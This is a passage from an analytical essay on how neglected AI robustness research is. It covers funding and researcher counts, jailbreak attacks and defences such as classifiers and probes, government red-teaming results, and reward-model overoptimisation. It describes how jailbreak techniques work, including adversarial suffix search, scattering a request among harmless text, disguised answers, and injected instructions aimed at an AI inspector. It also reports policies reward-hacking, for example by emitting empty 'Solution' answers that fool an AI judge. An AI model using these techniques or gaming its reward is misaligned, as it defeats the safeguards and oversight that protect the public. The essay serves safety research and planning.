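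Its older grants were more conventional and much smaller. The three described earlier came to about \$926,000 over three years. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* (2026) lists another \$330,792 over three years, for a total of about \$1.26 million, or \$420,000 a year.

FAR AI now has much more than that. *FAR.AI Secures Over \$30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments made in 2025 by Coefficient Giving and several other funders. The money also supports FAR AI's other research and its efforts to bring people into the field, so not all of it is spending on robustness.

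Safety funders therefore probably spend in the low tens of millions of dollars a year on robustness, broadly defined. This money is concentrated on language models, and it is more than GARD cost in its last year. If about a tenth of startup funding goes to research, as guessed earlier, it is also comparable to what one good season of startup funding would provide for research.

### How many safety researchers there are

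About 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked at organisations devoted to technical AI safety in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2022. This figure is the sum of staff estimates for about 70 organisations. It leaves out many academics and several Chinese institutes, and it includes some people who work partly on other things. Someone at one of the listed research centres thought the centre's true number was nearly twice the estimate.

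The count has no separate category for robustness, which falls in a large miscellaneous group along with methods for supervising AI systems and much else. The largest employer was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with about 50 people. The count placed them under evaluations, even though some test models for jailbreaks.

Conference papers give a rough idea of robustness's share of AI safety work. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify the papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Of these, 298 were mainly about adversarial robustness and 286 about red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), together making up a quarter. If a quarter of the 600 people worked on these topics, that would be about 150 people.

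That is probably too high, because researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations now produce most of the published work on safety topics. In 2026 only about 150 of 954 safety papers had a visible connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The search missed some connections, perhaps a tenth, but not enough to change this conclusion.

We can't tell from this who is safety-motivated. A professor may worry about human extinction without taking money from a safety funder, and a student on a safety fellowship may mainly want a publication. But it does weaken the idea that certain topics will be neglected unless people from safety organisations work on them. Early work by such people may have helped make the topics popular, in which case they deserve some credit for the growth. Even so, more researchers work on these topics today than in 2019.

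### Whether work on images has helped with language

TrojAI provides some of the most direct evidence on transfer, because it paid teams to look for the same kind of fault in image models, language models and other systems. The teams mainly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, they checked a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. In trigger inversion, they searched for an input that would set off the bad behaviour, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example.

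According to Reese and colleagues, a technique that works well for images often fails for language. The general approach stayed about the same, but teams had to do a lot of work each time they moved to a new kind of data. One reason is that a program can follow the gradient by adjusting a pixel's brightness in tiny steps, while text consists of separate words or word fragments with nothing in between. A search for a hidden phrase therefore has to try combinations, or use gradients only as a rough guide to which words to try next.

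Model size was another obstacle. Weight analysis worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones, where a trojan's traces were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion held up better as models grew, but it takes a lot of computing power. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

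These were fairly good conditions for transfer, because the teams already knew the methods and IARPA was paying them to adapt those methods to new systems. If moving from images to language was hard for them, work by image researchers who never attempt it will probably help even less with language models. But finding a hidden trigger depends heavily on what the possible inputs are, so research that depends less on the form of the input might carry over better.

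Adversarial training is a case where the idea has carried over but the result has so far been disappointing. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that it had failed to produce language-model agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals. One proposed improvement, latent adversarial training, brings the method closer to its origins in image research. As a language model processes a prompt $x$, it turns the words into long lists of numbers, its internal activations $h_\theta(x)$. The developer can perturb these numbers in the way that Mądry and colleagues perturbed pixels:

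$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, h_\theta(x)+\delta, y)$$

The only change from the earlier formula is that $\delta$ now alters the model's activations instead of its input. Because activations vary continuously, the developer can again use gradients rather than search through combinations of words. The norm limit has the same weakness as before, because some of the perturbations allowed by $\varepsilon$ will correspond to no prompt that anyone could write, and some real jailbreaks may shift the activations by more than $\varepsilon$.

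Coefficient Giving has awarded \$371,000 to Lin Li and Yarin Gal for work on this kind of training, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded \$371k grant*. So at least one large safety funder thinks a method adapted from image research may help protect language models, and is paying for the adaptation. This fits the TrojAI teams' experience that transfer takes deliberate work.

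Image research can also matter more directly, because many language models now accept images, and an attacker can hide part of a jailbreak in one. Several of the August papers concern attacks on such models. A defence that made the model's handling of images more robust would close off that route, but the attacker could still type the request, and attackers will use whichever route is easier.

This evidence suggests that some research transfers, mostly general methods and mostly when somebody works to adapt them. For work on images that nobody has tried to adapt, about 5% seems more reasonable than zero or 20%, but that figure is a judgement because the evidence doesn't give a percentage.

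### How much reaches the catastrophic cases

About 11% of the papers in the August tally concerned whether language models refuse harmful requests. If that share holds for the whole year and the guess about time per paper is right, roughly 165 to 320 full-time researchers work on misuse. Counting 5% of everyone else's work as well would raise the effective number to between 230 and 450, and counting 20% would raise it to between 430 and 840.

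The real number could be higher, since the filter misses many papers on language models and AI companies don't publish everything they do. It could also be lower, because much research on refusals uses requests, such as how to pick a lock, whose answers could never lead to a catastrophe. Either way, a newcomer who works on refusals joins hundreds of people, not the thousands that the size of the whole field would suggest. Under the $k/N$ rule with 5% transfer, adding one person to work on refusals is worth about six and a half times as much as adding one to a field of 1,500 to 2,900, if the two problems are equally important and tractable.

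Most work on hijacked agents protects businesses, but it may also help with the oversight of advanced AI. Suppose one model checks another's work for signs of sabotage. The inspected model could include instructions to the inspector in its work, which would amount to a prompt injection. Defences that stop an agent from following instructions on a malicious web page might therefore help an inspector ignore instructions in the work it checks. The inspector's problem is probably harder, because the text comes from a capable model that may have information about how inspectors work. Hijacked agents are the subject of 20% of papers, and if a tenth of that effort carried over to oversight, it would be equivalent to the work of about 30 to 60 people.

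The August list contains no direct work on reward models, so an estimate based on it depends entirely on how much other work transfers to them. At a transfer rate of 5%, the rest of the field contributes the equivalent of 75 to 145 people, and at 20%, 300 to 580. Any researchers whose papers the filter missed would add to these figures.

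## Whether language-model jailbreaks are still neglected

Jailbreaks are the usual example of a threat that safety-motivated researchers took up while most of the field was studying images. Few papers dealt with jailbreaks in early 2023, but by late 2026 AI companies, government institutes and hundreds of academics were working on them. Some kinds of jailbreak have received far more attention than others, and companies would have paid for some of the work anyway.

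### The attack of 2023

People found the first jailbreaks by hand, trying one trick after another. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program looked for a string of characters to add to the end of a harmful request so that a model would begin its answer by agreeing. It used the gradients of small open models to narrow down which characters to try next. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the team could not see.

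The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each commercial model complied with. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of several strings worked.

| Model | No attack | Best short string | Any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

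Claude 2 looks almost immune, but Zou and colleagues warned against reading much into the differences between models. One of the open models they used to find attacks was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks transfer easily between models related in this way. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter requests before the model read them, and a simple word game got past the filter. The choice of open model clearly mattered, since in one experiment attack strings found on models trained on Claude's replies worked better, on average across a range of other models, than strings found elsewhere.

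The team included both safety researchers and established robustness researchers. Andy Zou and Zifan Wang worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Zou was also at Carnegie Mellon University, as were Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. Nicholas Carlini, who kept the long list of papers on adversarial examples, was at Google DeepMind with Milad Nasr. The Center for AI Safety provided computing power, and DARPA, the US Air Force and Army, and the National Science Foundation funded the work. The DARPA agreement's number suggests it dates from 2015, so the agency probably did not have chatbots in mind.

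They said they were using jailbreaks to test alignment training in general, not just to address chatbots that say offensive things, and they thought their results would probably apply to other alignment aims too. Since defences for images had mostly failed, they also suggested looking for alternatives to repairing a model after it has learned to produce harmful material. That is a safety argument, although someone from computer security could have made it as well.

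Someone else would probably have found Zou and colleagues' attack before long. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, already worked on 95% of individual requests to the weaker of two open models, compared with 99% for their method. Their method did much better on the stronger model, Llama 2, when a single string had to work for many requests. It succeeded on 84% of requests not used in the search, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. The main difference between the methods is a small change to the search. At each step, AutoPrompt tries replacements at one position in the string, while the newer method tries them at every position. Zou and colleagues wrote that any dedicated team would eventually have discovered such techniques.

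On the other hand, Carlini and others had tried automatic search earlier in 2023 without getting it to work reliably. Zou and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to habit. Earlier attacks on text had targeted classifiers, where the altered text has to keep its meaning for the error to count, so few people had reason to try gibberish. As in Gilmer's complaint about images, researchers had kept a restriction that real attackers would ignore. Dropping it was a real contribution, but with so many people suddenly interested in chatbots, it probably brought the discovery forward by months rather than years.

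In 2023, Zou and colleagues could cite only a handful of papers on jailbreaks. By early 2025, Rando was asking other researchers to stop writing incremental jailbreak papers. The August 2026 list had about 25 papers on whether models refuse harmful requests, a rate of about 300 a year.

### Four kinds of defence

The oldest defence is refusal training, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to prefer the refusals. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. Refusal training adds little or nothing to the cost of running a model, but in 2023 it mostly prepared models for tricks that people wrote by hand.

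Developers can also train on attacks, as in adversarial training for images. This requires many jailbreaks, so they use other models to generate them. Anthropic describes known techniques to a model that has no safety training and asks it to invent variations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automatic searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one older Nvidia chip. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that new training techniques had made its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long exchanges.

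Other methods act on a model's internal activations. One is latent adversarial training, the method adapted from image research. Another is short-circuiting, which Zou and others introduced in 2024. It trains the model so that activations that normally lead to a harmful answer no longer produce a usable one. Researchers hope that a new jailbreak will still have to produce the same activations, even if its wording is unlike anything in the training data.

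A linear probe leaves the model as it is and only reads its activations $h$. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed $h$ in order to write its answer.

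The last kind of defence is a classifier, a second model that reads the request or the answer and can stop the exchange. An attacker then has to fool both models with the same text. Classifiers have produced some of the best results against jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues had doubted in 2023 that they would help, because detectors for altered images had "universally failed" against attackers who took them into account.

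### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first wrote a "constitution", a list of what a model may discuss, such as high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as buying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the team produced more by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They used the results to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its score as each piece of the answer appears and can stop it partway through.

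Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and says 183 took an active part. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400), and nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The best attacker got six answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. One person appeared to have won, but a bug had let the model continue for up to 128 word fragments after the classifier triggered a stop.

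The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a cheaper and less restrictive version, which concentrated on chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. They increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. As of early 2025, the prototype, not this more deployable version, was the one that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

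A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had broken the older design. Some attackers scattered a request among harmless material. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Each classifier checked only half of the conversation, so neither had enough information to detect these attacks. The attacks also make a model less competent. On a set of hard science questions, two attacks that combined both methods reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

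They replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the answer together with the request. This worked better but used more compute, so they put a filter that needs little compute in front of it. In the final version, a linear probe runs on every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than two similar classifiers would.

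Attackers in these tests had to get the model to answer eight questions. A weakness counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
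| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost. Assuming the oldest design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the newest adds less than 1%. The evidence that the newest design is also the most robust is thinner. It had one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, where the oldest design's rate would predict about 3.7, but at that rate chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps. Most of the drop in refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, did not come from the new design, because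 the older design's refusal rate in their own tests was only 0.073%.

A company will face better attackers than the people in its bounty programme. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of work on the final version. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote about the version with two external classifiers.

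### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, attacks companies' models with their cooperation and records how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, and Davies, who works there, give these comparisons:

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
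| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row implies that safeguards became about 40 times harder to break in half a year, but some of that improvement may come from patching known tricks. The testers broke the older system with a trick that was already public and had to invent a new one for the newer system. The row also shows how quickly an attack becomes easier once somebody publishes it, so a company that repairs weaknesses slowly benefits less from a defence that takes experts seven hours to break.

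Results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks and could not confirm that OpenAI's fixes worked. The security firm Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, UK AISI found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones.

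Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many of the jailbreaks known to the bounty company 0DIN worked on successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Testing of Fable 5 stopped early, so 11 is a minimum. The number of known jailbreaks that work can also fall a long way without new ones becoming much harder to find. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using 7,826 harmful requests and concluded that both "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That test covered ten categories of harm, so it is weak evidence about the few that Anthropic defends most heavily. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public had had access to the model for only three days.

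Attackers have automated more of their work too. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* noted in 2025 that skilled people were still better than automated methods at attacking language models. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If experts can automate the search for jailbreaks, the number of hours they need becomes a less useful measure of safety.

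### Whether companies would do it anyway

Businesses pay for protection against prompt injection because they can lose their own data or money to it. Researchers also give it more attention. The August 2026 list had nearly twice as many papers on attacks against agents as on refusals. OpenAI says its work on agent security with CAISI, a US government testing centre, was "already directly benefitting the end users" of its products.

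A jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon mostly hurts people who have never dealt with the AI company. The risk of lawsuits, new laws and a ruined reputation still gives the company reason to care, but it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing \$1 trillion by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard is worth \$100 million a year to society, but at most \$1 million a year to a company worth \$10 billion, even if a court held the company liable for all the damage. A company worth nearly \$1 trillion could lose almost that much, so its incentive would be much closer to society's.

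Biological misuse is one of the best-defended categories at the leading companies, although this reasoning suggests it should be badly defended. Testers needed five hours to break a model's biological safeguards but only ten minutes for other harms. One reason is that these safeguards cost little in lost business, since few customers ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous. UK AISI points out that misuse is easier to block when the same knowledge has few harmless uses. Another reason is that some companies have committed themselves to reducing misuse. Sharma and colleagues worked under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company pledged to do so as its models became more capable.

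Such commitments do not bind other companies. UK AISI found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. It attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences and which models it chooses to protect. So the claim that "companies would do this anyway" is true of only some companies, and someone looking for dangerous help can choose the least protected system.

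Cyberattacks are harder to deal with because attackers and paying customers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. Writing ransomware is prohibited. Breaking into a system to test its security is high-risk, since criminals do the same, and the classifiers block it for everyone until Anthropic can better recognise legitimate testers. Finding weaknesses that other models could also find is low-risk, though the classifiers still block a large share of these requests as a safety margin. Fixing known bugs is harmless, and Anthropic means to allow it. Widening the safety margin turns away some programmers, so commercial pressure works against this defence in a way it does not for biology.

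### What the shutdown of Fable 5 did to the incentive

In June 2026 the US government's response to a jailbreak disrupted Anthropic's business. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that investors had valued Anthropic at \$965 billion in May and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The possibility of another government-forced shutdown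 threatened that sale. DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Anthropic had already moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. After the shutdown, it trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports, opened a public programme for submitting jailbreaks and offered government testers early access to its safeguards.

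It is less clear that the pressure was directed at the most serious weaknesses. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes Anthropic officials making the same point to the administration before the controls took effect. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extremely strong. If a minor jailbreak can get a product shut down, companies will spend heavily on fixing weaknesses that might make headlines, and may delay fixing serious ones that attract less attention.

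Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a severity scale to help officials and companies judge which jailbreaks matter. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. In one of their examples, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have rated as severe in December 2021, when the flaw became public, but would rate zero today because ordinary scanners detect it.

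The law requires less than this episode might suggest. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with adversarial methods and to reduce serious risks. In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Neither law specifies how long a model must withstand an expert's attacks. The US government acted against Fable 5 under export controls, which do not set a standard for safeguards. Anthropic wants to develop such a standard with the government and its competitors, but describes it as voluntary.

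Outside testing also depends on companies' goodwill. Government testers have found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences, and Anthropic says it used those findings to improve its filters. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 the company did not give UK AISI its newest model before launch. UK AISI could still test the model after launch, but changes are easiest to make before then.

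### Whether safety researchers sped the work up

The case that safety-motivated researchers made a lasting difference to prompt injection is weak, because customers were going to lose money and companies would have noticed. Researchers such as Zou started early on jailbreaks and probably sped the field up by some months.

The case is better for defences against biological misuse, because customers weren't asking for them and the law didn't require them when Anthropic began. The people involved also had long-standing ties to the safety community. Catherine Olsson, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, co-wrote the 2025 classifier paper. Cunningham and colleagues thank Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, for his comments. FAR AI, CAISI and UK AISI attacked versions of their system.

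Methods also spread between companies. By 2025, OpenAI had its own two-stage system, in which a fast classifier detects biological topics and a slower one evaluates the answer. By July 2026, according to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI had added classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6's internal activations as it generates text. Anthropic had published details of its probes six months earlier, but OpenAI may have developed the idea independently, since other groups had published on probes before. If competitors defended against biological misuse sooner because of Anthropic's example, that influence may have mattered more than the classifiers themselves.

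One could test this by checking whether the companies whose models take five hours to break employ more safety-motivated people than those whose models take thirty minutes. However, UK AISI doesn't name the companies in its comparisons. The test would also have to control for companies' wealth, because the richest can afford both more safety staff and better defences.

### Where a newcomer would still add something

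Finding another jailbreak for a well-known chatbot is now a poor choice of project. Hundreds of people are looking for them, companies pay bounties, and OpenAI's search runs continuously on more computing power than a university group could afford. Building classifiers for Anthropic or OpenAI is important work, but both companies have money and can move staff to it within weeks, so much of what an additional researcher did would probably have been done anyway. Research on prompt injection against ordinary businesses is crowded for the same reason.

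Independent testing has more room for additional researchers. The footnote about outside experts shows that a large bounty programme can miss attacks that a few highly skilled testers find, and few organisations have both such testers and access to unreleased safeguards. Testers at a government agency or nonprofit can also choose what to examine without considering publicity or launch dates.

Companies with weak defences need methods that are cheap and easy to copy. A system that adds less than 1% to running costs makes it harder to justify leaving a model unprotected, but Anthropic's 2025 paper deliberately omits some details to protect the company's own security. An open version that a small company could install and test would reach models that the leading companies' staff never work on. In cybersecurity, a better way to tell professional testers from criminals would let companies narrow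 their safety margins without helping attackers. Companies would pay for that, so a newcomer should expect others to be working on it too.

Models that anyone can download are the least defended, because their users can retrain them and switch off any separate classifier. The main alternative defense is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well for open models of proteins and left other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo it. Companies earn little by making such protection last, and most jailbreak research does not help them do so.

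## Whether the robustness of reward models is neglected

The August 2026 list of papers on adversarial examples contained no work on reward models, but researchers often publish such work under the name "reward hacking". Most of their recent papers concern mistakes that a careful person could spot, and companies already have good reasons to fix those.

### Why training finds a reward model's mistakes

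Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. The developers then train a language model, which researchers call the policy, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

$\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi_0$ is the same model before this training began. $R(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over prompts and the policy's answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_0$. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that $\pi_0$ would rarely write. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized.

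The formula doesn't distinguish a good answer from a bad one that the reward model overrates. Suppose a good answer scores 8, and a string of gibberish scores 9 because of a flaw in the reward model. Once the policy produces the gibberish by chance, training makes that output more likely, even if nobody knows about the flaw. The policy can drift any distance if the score rises enough to offset the penalty for drifting.

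The penalty helps because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, which often come from $\pi_0$ or similar models. It also limits real improvement, because an answer far better than anything $\pi_0$ would write is also far from $\pi_0$.

### How true quality rises and then falls

The standard measurements come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against a reward model before true quality suffers. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the gold model.

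One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. If $d$ is the square root of the drift, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{true}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how fast the damage builds up. For reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, the formula that fitted was $d\,(a-b\log d)$.

If $a=1$ and $b=0.1$ in the best-of-$n$ formula, true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$ and falls back to zero at $d=10$, while the reward model's score keeps rising. These values only illustrate the shape of the curve. The drift in best-of-$n$ selection is $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching $d=5$ would require choosing among about 200 billion answers. The largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a $d$ of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results only up to $n=1{,}000$,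 so the larger experiment tested it on values of $n$ beyond those used to choose it.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on fairly short answers may learn that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve with the same spread, each extra point of score would bring half a point of true quality on average, so quality would rise more slowly but never fall.

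Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. The drift penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, which made it less useful than its place in the formula suggests, though Gao and colleagues warned that other settings might give a different result. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

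The study used models of GPT-3's generation. Later work has supported the general picture and added a part that was missing, the effect of the amount of human feedback. At MIT, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model of the problem the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the drift the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is how widely the true quality of possible answers varies, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit, so a developer should let the policy drift by about $\log(pM)$ and no further.

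More data is a weak remedy because the gain grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain means raising $M$ to the fourth power, such as from 1,000 to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but it also implies that each equal improvement requires multiplying the data.

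The proof assumes that the developer chose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. In practice, developers can collect new comparisons after seeing what the policy has learned to exploit. Aouad and colleagues did not resolve that case.

### Training reward models on attacks

Developers can also look for a reward model's flaws before the policy does. At NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model $R_1$ overrates. It earned the most for answers with a high value of

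$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y),$$

where $R_2$ is another reward model and $\lambda$ a constant, usually above 1. The answer also had to score better on $R_1$ than an ordinary model's average answer. If $R_1$ rates an answer highly and $R_2$ rates it very poorly, $R_1$ is probably wrong.

The attack worked against three of the best reward models on a public ranking. Human judges checked about 50 cases for each model and confirmed the mistake in 100%, 83% and 79% of them. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another overlooked gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated answers without punctuation.

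Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 such answers to the training data as examples of bad ones, retrained the reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds their attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but this took three times as much compute. In a test with a gold model, quality peaked only slightly higher than before, and the main benefit was that it fell less afterwards. That matters a great deal if a developer can't tell when quality has peaked and stop training there, but little otherwise.

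Tamber at the University of Waterloo, with Oyarhoseini and Lin, asked in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) whether a defence against one attack helps against others. The attacker edits a bad answer for up to 512 steps to try to make it outscore a good one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Training of the reward model | Typos and shuffled words | Word swaps guided by gradients | Plausible word swaps |
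|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Projected gradient descent | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| Four methods combined | 63% | 65% | 97% |

Tamber and colleagues applied a single step of projected gradient descent, the method that Mądry and colleagues used on images, to the numbers that represent each word. This lowered the attacks' success rates by only one to four percentage points. It is some of the most direct evidence on whether image research helps reward models, and it suggests that the standard technique helps very little by itself. The combined training did much better against two of the attacks but hardly reduced the success of plausible word swaps, although these then needed 83 edits on average instead of 49.

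The practical gain was modest. An AI judge preferred chatbots trained on the hardened reward model in 46% of comparisons and those trained on the ordinary one in 40% or 43%, depending on the drift penalty. The judge, itself a language model, may have had some of the same blind spots as the reward models.

*HARVE* (2026) describes a repair that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. A reward model's last step is a weighted sum of its internal activations, and the method removes the part of those weights that responds to known tricks. The accompanying benchmark has 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers covering 13 kinds of trick, and tests across eight reward models found severe failures on some kinds. Like the other methods, the repair requires examples of the trick.

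### Language models as judges

Many developers now grade answers with an AI judge, a general language model given grading instructions, instead of a purpose-built reward model. In mathematics they often give the judge the correct solution to compare with, which ought to make it hard to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Tencent AI Lab, Princeton and elsewhere, describes a training run that collapsed despite this safeguard. The answers from the model being trained shrank to fewer than 30 word fragments. It had learned to write openings such as "Solution" with nothing after them, and the judge kept marking these as correct.

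Zhao and colleagues tried ten such empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. These are the rates of wrongful approval on one set of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Average of ten empty answers | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
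| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% |

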